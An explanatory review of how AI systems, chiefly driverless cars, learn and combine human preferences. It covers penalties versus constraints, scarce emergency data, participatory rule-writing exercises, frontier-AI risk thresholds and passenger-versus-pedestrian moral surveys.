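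Later methods make more use of context:

- *AllotNet* keeps several sets of weights and uses recorded facts about a case to decide how much each set counts.
- *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (2026) predicts a whole distribution of preferences from the context. It predicted choices in new contexts more accurately than the four methods compared with it.
- *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) adapts a model to a few example choices at the time of use and estimates how uncertain the result is. A car with such a model could keep to a cautious default whenever the uncertainty was high.

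### Penalties and limits

A system that has learned what people dislike can use this knowledge in two ways. It can subtract a penalty from its reward, choosing the behavior x that maximizes

reward(x) − λ × discomfort(x)

or it can treat discomfort as a constraint and maximize the reward among behaviors for which

discomfort(x) ≤ τ

Here λ is the size of the penalty and τ is the limit.

Suppose a car's fast approach to a crossing raises passengers' discomfort from 2 to 4, and their limit is 3. The car gains 1 point for each second saved and loses 6 for each unit of added discomfort. If the fast approach saves 10 seconds, the car gains 10 points and loses 12, so it approaches slowly. On a longer road where the fast approach saves 20 seconds, the gain exceeds the 12-point penalty and the car goes fast. If the car instead has to keep discomfort within the limit of 3, it approaches slowly on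 both roads.

Lindner, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2022), in *Interactively Learning Preference Constraints in Linear Bandits*, found the same pattern in a driving simulator. The car first had to hold a target speed while staying in its lane and away from other cars. When they changed the task to pulling over at the side of the road, the original penalty for leaving the lane was so strong that the car didn't pull over. When they blocked the road with three vehicles, the penalty for getting close was too weak, and the car tried to drive between them. When they used constraints instead of penalties, the car pulled over in the first case and stopped in the second without any adjustment.

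Constraints carry over better than penalties because a penalty gives discomfort a weight relative to a particular goal, and that weight may no longer be right when the goal or the road changes. A limit on discomfort isn't defined in terms of the goal, so it can stay the same.

A braking limit learned on ordinary trips is too low for an emergency, so the limit has to depend on context or be expressed as a quantity that means much the same in different situations. Time to collision may be such a quantity, because passengers in Stange's study kept it nearly constant at two speeds.

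Constraints learned by watching experts can also be misleading. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), an algorithm that learns this way tends to find the states from which failure is unavoidable, instead of the failure itself. For example, expert drivers at 50 km/h on a dry road would always brake before an obstacle came within 12 metres, because even slowing at 8 m/s² they couldn't stop in a shorter distance. An algorithm might learn "stay 12 metres away" when the real rule is "don't hit anything". That distance would be too short on a wet road with half the grip, where the car would need 24 metres to stop. Asking people directly whether a behavior is acceptable, as Lindner and colleagues' method does, should reduce this problem.

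Rewards can also carry over when experts demonstrate a task under sufficiently different conditions, according to earlier work that Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) build on in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. But weighted rewards are poorly suited to preferences that change abruptly at a limit. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports this limitation in its own system, which adjusts weights to suit a passenger's emotions and tendency to motion sickness. The system improved the average emotion score in seven of nine simulated scenarios and caused no collisions. A separate safety supervisor could override it, sometimes exceeding the ordinary limits on motion, as most passengers would presumably want in an emergency.

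### Cars that adapt to their users

Researchers have recently tried several ways of adapting a car's driving to its user. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (Theiner, Hirt et al., 2025) uses preferential Bayesian optimization, which chooses pairs of rides for a passenger to compare. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz, 2025) lets users set the weights of the driving objectives. *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Li, Ren et al., 2025) introduces TrajHF, which adjusts a trained driving model to match recordings of a particular style. *RESPOND* (Chen, Huang et al., 2025) combines a language model with fixed rules and a memory of past situations. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang et al., 2026)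 combines a profile of the driver with instructions in everyday language.

| System | Takes in | Puts out | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferential Bayesian optimization | Choices between pairs of rides | Five weights for the software that plans the car's path | A simulated passenger on a 2.4 km track |
| Adjustable weights | Camera view, vehicle data, route and four weights | Steering, throttle and braking | Seven routes in CARLA, a driving simulator |
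| TrajHF | Camera and laser-scanner data, recent motion | A path for the next four seconds | Recorded driving, including 199 clips judged by five annotators |
| RESPOND | A risk map of nearby vehicles, corrections from a user | Decisions such as slowing or changing lane | A highway simulator and 53 recorded lane changes judged by experts |
| Drive My Way | Camera view, vehicle data, route, driver profile and instructions | Steering, throttle and braking | CARLA, with ten people rating the results |

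None of these tests put a passenger in a moving car, and real people took part only as drivers, annotators or judges. Some other research has gone further. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, Talk2Drive, which used GPT-4 to interpret passengers' commands. It reduced how often people took over, but only in parking and at simplified intersections with little traffic. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) is a study with a test group.

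Learning from a passenger's choices can take a lot of driving. Theiner and colleagues found it impractical to learn more than three weights this way without prior knowledge, so they first gave the algorithm 243 comparisons from a virtual passenger that chose rides resembling recorded human driving. In one run, the original method needed about 60 comparisons to match what the new method achieved after one. Each comparison took two laps of the track, so the new method saved almost 290 km of driving. But people may not want a car to drive as humans do, and Basu's participants generally preferred a gentler style than their own.

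Setting the weights directly avoids those laps, and it clearly changed how the car drove in Surmann and colleagues' system. On one turn, sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² with all the weight on comfort and peaked at 4.2 m/s² with all of it on aggressiveness. But the car drove poorly, completing only 57% of its routes on average even though it was allowed to ignore traffic lights. In an emergency, a user would also have to notice the danger and change the weights before the car reached the pedestrian. The car's response therefore has to come from the fixed part of its reward, which covers collisions and braking for hazards.

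Two of the systems aim to match a driving style rather than find out what passengers want. TrajHF rewards a planned path according to how closely it follows a recorded path that fits the "aggressive" style. On average, annotators judged that the adjusted model matched this style at least as well as the original in 75% of clips. Li and colleagues had chosen clips on which the original model clearly missed the style, so the figure probably overstates the improvement. In one scene, the original model stayed behind vulnerable road users, such as cyclists, while the adjusted model used the opposite lane to pass them. The study did not ask the people being passed for their views.

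For *Drive My Way*, 30 people each drove 20 scenarios in a simulator, and evaluators rated how closely the system's driving resembled that of particular drivers. The average ratings reported for four drivers were between 7.8 and 8.7 out of 10.

The two newest designs differ most in what a user can change in an emergency. RESPOND calculates a risk level from 0 to 1, based on the vehicles ahead and behind. Below 0.75, it follows the user's personal style. At 0.75 or above, it ignores that style and uses actions that have worked before, fixed safety rules and, where necessary, the language model's judgment. In *Drive My Way*, a language model sets the weights, comfort limits and minimum time to collision from the user's instruction and a description of the scene, and experts review them. Aggressive instructions allow a shorter time to collision, so a passenger in a hurry could reduce the safety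 margin of the person in front of the car. In emergency-braking scenarios, these instructions lowered the driving score, which reflects progress and safety, by 0.9 to 11.1 points out of 100 for all four drivers reported.

RESPOND applies a personal driving style only when the risk is low. This is a sensible safeguard, but the paper's results show that it isn't enough. After 20 steps of human feedback, a "sporty" version averaged 70 km/h instead of 61 km/h. It crashed in 20% of the 30-second test drives, while the standard version never crashed in the same setting. Choices made at low risk had presumably led to situations from which the car couldn't recover. A limit on personal style therefore has to cover speed and following distance before anything goes wrong.

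### Too few emergencies to learn from

Suppose one stop in 10,000 is an emergency, and a company asks for a comparison after every hundredth stop. A million stops will produce 10,000 comparisons, about one of which will concern an emergency. A model could get that one wrong and still predict 99.99% of the answers correctly. The company could give that comparison 1,000 times as much weight, but it would still have only one passenger's opinion about emergencies.

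The recorded data are similarly lopsided. TrajHF trained its original model on up to 487,812 clips but found only 4,489 for the aggressive style, even using records of drivers taking over from the car. In all of highD, a large set of drone recordings of German highways, Chen and colleagues found only 53 lane changes that put the following car less than four seconds from a collision.

A car's own behavior limits the data further. If it brakes at 8 m/s² in every emergency, no passenger will experience 5 m/s² in one, and the company can't test the gentler braking in emergencies on a public road.

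One response is to choose questions carefully. If a passenger's limit is between 0 and 8 m/s² and the answers are consistent, five yes-or-no questions that each halve the remaining range can narrow it to an interval of 0.25 m/s². Lindner and colleagues' algorithm applies a similar idea to many features at once. It doesn't ask about behaviors that are clearly acceptable, clearly unacceptable or worse than one already known to be acceptable.

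Their algorithm needed fewer answers than the alternatives, but still about 100,000 to guarantee the right result with 95% confidence. Under less strict statistical assumptions, it needed about 1,000 and, with suitable settings, still gave the right result every time, though this was no longer guaranteed. If every answer required a 30-second ride, collecting them would take about eight hours instead of 833. Villin and colleagues similarly reduced the number of expert demonstrations needed by choosing the conditions in which to collect them.

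Targeted questions can ensure that half of a company's data concerns emergencies, but passengers still have to imagine the emergency or experience it in a simulator, so even well-chosen questions can't correct for hypothetical bias or the empathy gap.

Synthetic scenarios let researchers create emergencies on demand. The 30 drivers in *Drive My Way* faced pedestrian crossings and vehicles cutting in, examples of which might take years to collect on real roads. Simulating the passengers too takes even less effort, but it can only show whether an algorithm recovers preferences that somebody has programmed, not what people want. The passenger in Theiner's experiment was a formula based on recorded laps, and *AllotNet* was tested on an artificial population whose preferences its developers had chosen.

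What a system learns in simulation may also fail on real roads. RESPOND was instructed to keep up with surrounding traffic so that it wouldn't drive too slowly in the simulator. In the real recordings, this sometimes made it favor accelerating when nearby vehicles were unusually fast. It also calculated risk mainly from the front of each vehicle, which could misjudge the danger around a long truck.

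The few real emergencies may therefore be more useful for testing a model than for training it. Experts judged RESPOND's decision safer than the human driver's in 45 of the 53 lane changes, or 85%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 73% to 92%. A company with a similar number of real emergencies could discover that its braking limit was badly wrong, but it would need far more cases to choose between 6 and 7 m/s².

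## Involving affected people in writing the rules

In the methods described so far, a researcher or company usually chooses the questions and other people answer them. Suppose a company asks people who live near a school whether its cars should brake at 6 or 7 m/s² in an emergency. From 50 km/h, the harder braking shortens the braking distance by about 2 metres. A parent might instead want the cars to pass the school at 30 km/h, which would shorten the braking distance by about 10 metres even at 6 m/s², but the company's question doesn't offer that option.

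Participatory specification means writing the rules for an AI system's behavior together with the people it affects. Participants can change the questions, as the parent did, and add situations the designers overlooked. A blind pedestrian, for example, might ask how she can tell that a quiet electric car has stopped for her. Participants can also change the rule, perhaps by replacing a limit on braking with a limit on speed.

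A small panel can't replace a large survey, however. If 80% of a random panel of 40 people accept a rule, the share among the whole public could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%. In a survey of 1,000 people, the range would be about 77% to 82%. It therefore makes sense to use a panel to help decide what to ask and a larger survey to measure how many people accept each rule.

### From a list of people to a tested rule

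The full procedure has seven steps: find out who is affected, recruit them, show them matched cases, let them discuss the cases, combine their judgments, draft a rule, and bring it back to them for testing.

A company already knows who its users are. To find the bystanders, it has to look through crash reports, street maps and complaints. Reports of Zoox's two crashes in April 2024, for example, would have shown that motorcyclists were among them.

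Random selection is a fair way to recruit people, but it can miss small groups. If 2% of a city's residents use wheelchairs, a random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including none of them. The company can reserve places for wheelchair users, as long as it doesn't treat the panel's vote as an estimate of what the whole city thinks.

Matched cases differ in only one respect. In one case, a car approaches a crossing at 50 km/h with a motorcyclist close behind it and a pedestrian waiting at the kerb. In the other, the pedestrian steps out when the car is 20 metres away. If participants want different braking in the two cases, the reason must be the step into the road. Repeating both cases without the motorcyclist shows how much weight people give to his safety, and whether they give it less weight in an emergency.

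In the discussion, participants hear evidence, such as stopping distances, and one another's reasons. A motorcyclist can explain how little time he has to react when the car ahead brakes hard. Each person should write down a private judgment before and after the discussion, so the organizers can see who changed their mind and whether a few confident speakers swayed everyone in the same direction.

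Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, studied the effect of generative AI on the news by having one group make proposals and another judge them. The first group read short stories set five years in the future, each about a harm such as misinformation or unemployment. Each participant then made 12 proposals, naming people or organizations that could prevent the harm and what each should do. After merging duplicates, the researchers had 228 proposals covering ten harms, none of them an emergency. The second group rated how much they agreed with the proposals and how urgent each one was. A language model turned the results into one-page fact sheets for policymakers.

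This arrangement lets ordinary people propose ideas the organizers hadn't considered, then tests whether anyone else supports them. But the researchers still made many of the choices. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and a policy expert on the team replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms with others that seemed better suited to government action. The team also removed proposals that weren't policies, such as asking families to confront relatives addicted to AI-generated content.

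A draft rule needs testing on cases that weren't used to write it, so that participants can correct it before it causes a crash. If participants agree that a car may brake at up to 8 m/s² for any living thing in its path, the organizers could describe the pile-up in Phoenix after a Waymo braked for a cat. Some participants might then want to limit the rule to people, and others might keep it but require a larger gap between the car and the traffic behind it.

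### Food donations and chatbots

WeBuildAI, a 2019 project led by Min Kyung Lee, followed many of these steps with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food to organizations that distribute it. Donors, volunteers, recipient organizations and staff compared pairs of possible destinations for a donation, which differed in features such as distance and local poverty. The researchers built a model of each person's judgments and let participants check whether it represented their views. For each donation, the algorithm used each person's model to rank the destinations, combined the rankings in a Borda count vote, and recommended the destinations with the most points. Participants also considered how much each group's vote should count, and gave the nonprofit's staff the most weight.

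Lee and colleagues reported that the algorithm made the distribution fairer. The process also revealed inconsistencies in the staff's decisions. The comparisons concerned ordinary deliveries, so they can't show where participants would want food to go after a flood.

Collective Constitutional AI applied a similar idea to a language model. In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on principles for a chatbot and suggest their own. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses in training to judge and revise its answers. About half of the ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had written itself.

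The researchers trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. In March 2024, Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. Participants had voted on general principles and were not asked separately about emergencies.

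OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise of similar size that covered more countries. OpenAI wanted to compare public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. Each person reviewed between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, explained the ranking and rated criteria for a good answer. Participants could also write their own criteria, and they didn't have to read the Spec.

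A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate support for the Spec, because the model had already learned from data on human preferences and could have agreed with participants for reasons unrelated to the Spec.

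OpenAI's researchers used the disagreements to draft changes, partly by hand and partly with another language model. The company adopted some of the changes, postponed others and set the rest aside. It had some reason to be selective, since participants judged one conversation at a time, while the company also had to consider whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation. But participants had no chance to weigh that risk or see the final proposals. They supplied evidence for the rules but didn't help write them.

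The exercise had no separate set of emergencies either. The closest case was a conversation that hinted at suicidal intent. A researcher who read the responses inferred that participants would want the model to take such hints into account, but the automated method missed this. Urgent cases can evidently appear among ordinary ones, and a company that summarizes thousands of answers automatically may overlook them.

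*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) made more use of the criteria from the same exercise. Participants had rated each criterion from −10, for something the chatbot should avoid, to 10, for something it should do. After cleaning the data, the team had about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests. Some conflicted. For a question about universal basic income, one criterion was to give arguments on both sides and another was to take a clear, one-sided position. So the team also produced a shorter list, usually with four popular, compatible criteria per request.

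To test the criteria, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The criteria matched the average of everyone's rankings on about three-quarters of pairs, so they are a better guide to average opinion than to any one person's. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the shorter list often reflects the dominant views among participants. Criteria that participants wrote in were also at a disadvantage, because nobody else could see or support them.

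Written criteria appeal to designers mainly because people can argue with them. A ranking shows that someone preferred one answer, while a criterion such as "warn the user about the legal risks" gives a reason that another participant can dispute. OpenAI was still pursuing the approach in March 2026, when its *Our approach to the Model Spec* described collective alignment as one of the public feedback mechanisms the company was investing in.

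### Wishes that come with conditions

People who can only rank prepared answers can't express a wish that none of the answers satisfies. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that language models tend to produce answers too similar to capture the main ways people's values differ. Researchers could learn much more when they prompted the models to make the options deliberately different. A company would have the same problem if it asked pedestrians to rank four braking rates but gave them no choice of speed.

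Another solution is to let people describe what they want in their own words. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed 1,500 such descriptions from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. Even the people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert consensus, and others wanted to hear unpopular views.

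Some features divided people. Of those who mentioned how human an AI should seem, 57% wanted it to be more humanlike and 33% objected. Opinions on guardrails, the restrictions meant to prevent harmful answers, split 65% to 23%, with some people regarding them as censorship. A designer who looked only at the majority would miss that a restriction one user finds protective can offend another.

Many people also attached conditions to their wishes. One wanted the AI to avoid abusive language "unless expressly requested", and others wanted different behavior for professional work and storytelling. These answers have the form of a rule with an exception, which people can't express by choosing between two responses. However, the conditions weren't entirely spontaneous, because the survey question invited people to mention different contexts and gave professional help and storytelling as examples.

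The survey didn't ask about emergencies separately, although one person wanted the AI to encourage users in severe psychological distress to seek help. Answers averaged 40 words, and half of the participants finished the survey of about 20 questions within 13 minutes. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers as what came to mind first, so participants who didn't mention emergencies may still have strong opinions once somebody describes one.

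The conditions in these answers mostly gave control to the user, which is reasonable for the style of a chatbot's replies. But in a car, a rule like "approach slowly unless the passenger asks for more speed" would give the passenger control over the pedestrian's safety. A driving rule needs conditions about the situation on the road as well as the user's request.

### Driverless cars in Britain

Britain's government commissioned a public dialogue on automated vehicles in 2018 and 2019, with workshops where people learned about the technology and discussed it. Participants wanted proof that the vehicles were safe and clarity about who would be responsible when something went wrong. Because the workshops dealt with the technology as a whole, they produced conditions for introducing it but no separate limits for routine and emergency driving.

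The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The surveys by Liu and Shariff used a different standard, comparing driverless cars with human drivers in general or with the average driver. The Act also requires ministers to consult organizations that represent the industry, road users and road safety.

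The statement was still a draft in September 2026, more than two years after the Act became law. *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), by the transport technology industry body ITS UK, calls the statement a strong and sensible foundation. It lists obeying traffic rules, responding to hazards, behaving predictably and protecting vulnerable road users among the key areas.

That list has no separate area for emergencies, though responding to hazards comes close. The areas can also conflict in an emergency. Braking at 8 m/s² for a child protects a vulnerable road user, but the motorcyclist behind may find it unpredictable. Nearly everyone would support each principle on its own, so a consultation that asked about them one at a time would reveal little. Asking about matched cases would show which principle people want the car to put first, and whether their answer changes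 when the child is still on the pavement.

Local inquiries can add situations that a national statement may treat only in general terms. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) covers the criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services in the city. Besides road danger and congestion, it has sections on accessibility, passenger safeguarding and interaction with the emergency services. A firefighter is more likely than a passenger to think of the case where a car that has correctly stopped for a pedestrian is blocking a fire engine.

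### Risk limits for frontier AI

The most capable AI models, often called frontier AI, could affect nearly everyone, including people who never use them. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should decide when a model is too dangerous. Researchers at the University of Oxford, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, conducted the study together. They invited 379 experts in 2024, and 166 took part.

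Experts scored 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They firmly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments do so (−0.42). They favored panels that included companies, governments, academics, civil society and affected people (1.08). The table shows whose input they wanted.

| Source of input | Average score |
|---|---|
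| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organizations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organizations | 1.19 |
| AI companies | 1.12 |
| People most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

The experts supported input from every group but rated input from the public lowest. Some worried that people without technical knowledge would have little to contribute. That is a fair objection to asking the public how to test a model for dangerous abilities. It is a weaker objection to asking them how much risk is worth taking, as in the SARA survey of Australians, because technical expertise doesn't settle that question.

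The experts were neutral (−0.02) about basing limits on revealed preferences, as Starr had done. They were slightly more favorable to expert opinion, limits from other industries and cost-benefit analysis, which all scored about 0.6. None of the 13 groups of statements dealt with whether the acceptable risk should change in an emergency, such as a pandemic in which a government might want to use a risky model to design a vaccine.

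Schuett and colleagues also ran a public consultation on the OECD's AI website for about two months, and 45 people responded. They had to answer open-ended questions on topics such as limits on computing power, and most had to log in with an online account. At least three had also taken part in the expert survey. The consultation collected useful arguments, but it can't show what the public would accept.

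AI companies have shown even less evidence of consulting the public. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, 12 companies published safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these against 65 criteria. Almost all the companies scored 0% on whether they sought outside guidance, including public input, on how much risk to tolerate. Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on published research and information shared within the industry, neither of which is public consultation.

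The finding holds across companies even though their frameworks' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. OpenAI is the most striking case because it asked roughly 1,000 people how its chatbots should answer questions, but its framework described no similar exercise on catastrophic risk.

The scores cover only what the frameworks contain, so a company may have consulted people without recording it there. Six other companies had promised frameworks but hadn't published any. Anthropic replaced its framework in February 2026, after the assessment ended.

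The frameworks would also be hard to present to the public, because none of them combined a harm with a probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI set its figure for misuse at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Neither company gave the probability it would accept. A citizens' panel couldn't judge whether such a limit was too high until the company added a probability.

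### Objections to participation

One common criticism is that companies consult people for show. Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, studied people who influence AI systems without having a direct relationship with them. They interviewed three people from each of four groups: researchers, developers, activists and workers who supply or label data. From these interviews and earlier theory, they describe meaningful participation as a ladder with three rungs:

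- Informedness means knowing and understanding enough to decide whether to take part.
- Consent means being able to agree or refuse without coercion.
- Agency means being able to shape the outcome.

Each rung depends on the ones below it. For example, accepting a website's terms of service is poor evidence of consent if hardly anyone understands them. Even informed volunteers may lack agency. Ajmani and colleagues cite a review of participatory AI projects in which some researchers tried to "fix" participants' opinions instead of engaging with them. A company would be doing the same if it kept explaining its braking data to pedestrians until they stopped objecting.

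With only 12 interviews, the study can't show how common these problems are. Its ladder also suits someone deciding whether to contribute data better than it suits a pedestrian, who will meet the cars on her street whether or not she joins a panel. If the panel persuades the company to slow its cars near the school, she gains some agency without having consented to the cars.

Publishing what happened to each proposal would make token consultation easier to detect. OpenAI did some of this by releasing participants' responses and discussing changes it had declined. Participants had no veto, as in the community consultations before emergency medical trials, but outsiders could compare participants' requests with the changes OpenAI made.

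Critics also point out that participants rarely resemble the people affected. All of OpenAI's participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found only one participatory version of a constitution, and it was limited to US citizens. Their own data came from English-speaking online workers. Recruiting more widely can help. The dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism*, for example, contains 233,319 comparisons in several languages from people in five countries.

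Even five countries are a small sample for a chatbot used around the world. But a car's braking rule mainly affects people along the car's routes, so 40 well-chosen residents may be more useful than thousands of people elsewhere. The group would still need to include people who are hard to recruit, such as children, who are at risk of being hit but can't easily attend an evening workshop. Parents and teachers can speak for them, though their concerns may differ from the children's.

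A third complaint is that participation produces vague principles. "Protect vulnerable road users" doesn't specify how hard a car should brake, whether at 4 or 8 m/s², and the 49% of people who asked for truthfulness would disagree about what it required. The criteria in *CoVal* are more precise because people wrote them for particular requests, but a criterion about universal basic income doesn't help with a question about medicine. Matched cases offer a compromise in which participants agree on a general principle, apply it to several crossings and revise the wording wherever it gives a result they don't want.

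Participation can also be slow, because recruiting a panel and bringing drafts back to it would take time. Britain's safety principles were long delayed, though that doesn't prove consultation was the cause. Automating the work helps only partly. OpenAI found that reading people's reasons by hand becomes impractical when there are many of them, but its automated method missed some of the subtler ones.

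A standing panel could shorten the process because its members would already know the system and one another. If a company discovered that its cars were braking for shadows, it could correct the software at once and bring the change to the panel afterwards. The company could commit to letting the new rule lapse on a set date unless the panel had reviewed it, so that temporary fixes wouldn't become permanent without anyone's agreement.

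## When users and bystanders want different things

People may agree on a rule for everyone's cars and still not want to ride in a car that follows it. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports this finding from six online surveys of Americans. The surveys covered the most extreme conflict between users and bystanders, in which a car can save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

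### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

In the first survey, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how cars should be programmed, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties), and the median answer was 85. In another survey, 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

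People answered differently when asked about buying a car. In a survey of 259 people, some imagined riding with a family member. Their median likelihood of buying a car that would protect them was 50 out of 100, compared with 19 for a car that would sacrifice them both to save more pedestrians, although they still tended to consider the sacrifice moral. In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. They gave a car that would kill its passenger to save ten people a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy.

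Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, because each buyer is tempted to choose a car that protects its passengers while hoping everyone else chooses one that minimizes casualties. A law could require all cars to minimize casualties, but people disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of considering a purchase was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. The law might therefore cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying the adoption of safer cars.

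Nobody in these surveys was buying a car, so the figures are weak evidence about sales. The gap between the two kinds of car is probably more reliable, since surveys tend to measure trade-offs better than total demand. Asking people to imagine a family member in the car may also have widened the gap. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) points out that people who imagined riding alone slightly preferred the car that minimized casualties, and that most cars carry only one person.

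Later experiments confirmed that people's answers depend on where they imagine themselves. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, randomly assigned 325 people, with an average age of 24, to answer as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The car had to kill either its one passenger or one, two, five or ten pedestrians. For every number of pedestrians, people answering as passengers were the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and those answering as pedestrians were the most willing.

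The disagreement had limits. In Mayer and colleagues' experiments, most people in all three roles wanted the car to save several other lives over their own. A separate experiment with indirect questions found no sign that people said this to look good. In *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism*, Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues (2017) had people drive in virtual reality. The drivers generally spared the larger group, even in a test that involved sacrificing themselves. Nobody's life was really at stake in any of these experiments.

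### From rare dilemmas to everyday risk

These scenarios are versions of the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* argues that they distract people from how driverless cars work and from the ethical questions the cars really raise. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that a car could face such a choice. A car going slowly enough to choose whom to hit can probably avoid hitting anyone, and one going too fast to avoid a crash probably lacks the control to choose.

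Bonnefon and colleagues reply that even very unlikely events will happen once millions of driverless cars are on the road, and that the software needs a rule for them in any case. The second point is weaker than it sounds, because a company can adopt a rule such as "stay in the lane and brake as hard as possible" without deciding whose life matters more.

*Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles* (Keeling, 2019) gives a better reason to study these cases. They can test a principle even if they never occur. Suppose a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. A car could brake and let him hit the crowd, or ram him and save everyone else. Keeling argues that the car is allowed to brake. If so, "minimize deaths" can't be the whole rule, and it matters whether the car causes a harm or fails to prevent one. That distinction also applies to ordinary driving.

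In ordinary driving, unlike in the trolley problem, nobody knows who, if anyone, will be hurt. A car that moves away from a cyclist on its right gets closer to the vehicle on its left, which shifts a small risk from one person to another. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, asked 1,807 Germans to make this tradeoff. Each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and could slide it to any of 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely, and least likely with the car in the middle, but would kill everyone involved.

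On average, participants moved the self-driving car away from the vehicle with more people in it. They moved it about as far when they imagined riding in it themselves, even though leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. Nearly all who answered a follow-up question understood this added risk. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the social dilemma may shrink when people face a risk of death instead of certain death.

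That is encouraging, but the sacrifice was small. With five people on one side and one on the other, participants who imagined themselves in the car moved it only about eight positions further from the fuller vehicle than when the numbers were equal. More than half of the 4,104 people who began the survey failed the comprehension questions, so the result applies only to people who understood a fairly abstract task. Passengers may also show less concern for others in real choices than in imagined ones.

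### Where passengers and pedestrians agree

In everyday traffic, users and bystanders sometimes want the same thing. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, tested this with a real automated car at a crosswalk on a Spanish university campus. Thirty-two people took part in pairs. One person rode in the car while the other crossed in front of it, and then they swapped roles.

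The car approached at 30 km/h. It started braking either 40 metres before the crosswalk, at 0.86 m/s², or 20 metres before it, at 1.73 m/s². In half of these runs, a light strip on the bumper changed from red to green when braking began, and a screen inside showed a message that the car had detected a pedestrian. The car always stopped in these runs, but participants didn't know it would. In a preliminary run, it had driven through without stopping.

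After each run, passengers rated their confidence in the car from 1 to 7, and pedestrians used the same scale to rate their confidence that it would yield. The averages below come from the published counts of answers.

| Braking | Light strip and screen | Passengers' confidence | Pedestrians' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and gentle | Off | 5.9 | 5.3 |
| Late and harder | Off | 5.0 | 4.7 |
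| Early and gentle | On | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Late and harder | On | 5.5 | 5.3 |

Both groups gave their highest ratings to early, gentle braking with the signals on. Without the signals, gentle braking had no statistically significant effect on pedestrians' confidence, but their behavior showed a clearer preference. When the car braked early, they stepped into the lane while it was farther away, with or without the light.

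Pedestrians said they felt more confident with the light, even when the car braked late, but they didn't cross any earlier. Izquierdo and colleagues infer that the car's motion influenced the pedestrians' decision more than the light did. A company that only asked pedestrians how they felt might conclude that a light could make up for late braking.

Passengers and pedestrians probably agreed because both wanted early evidence that the car would stop. Early braking also delayed the passenger by only about 2.4 seconds, as calculated from the stopping formula. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a passenger is in a hurry, a pedestrian appears suddenly or a motorcyclist is close behind. Even the harder stop was gentle compared with emergency braking, and no children took part.

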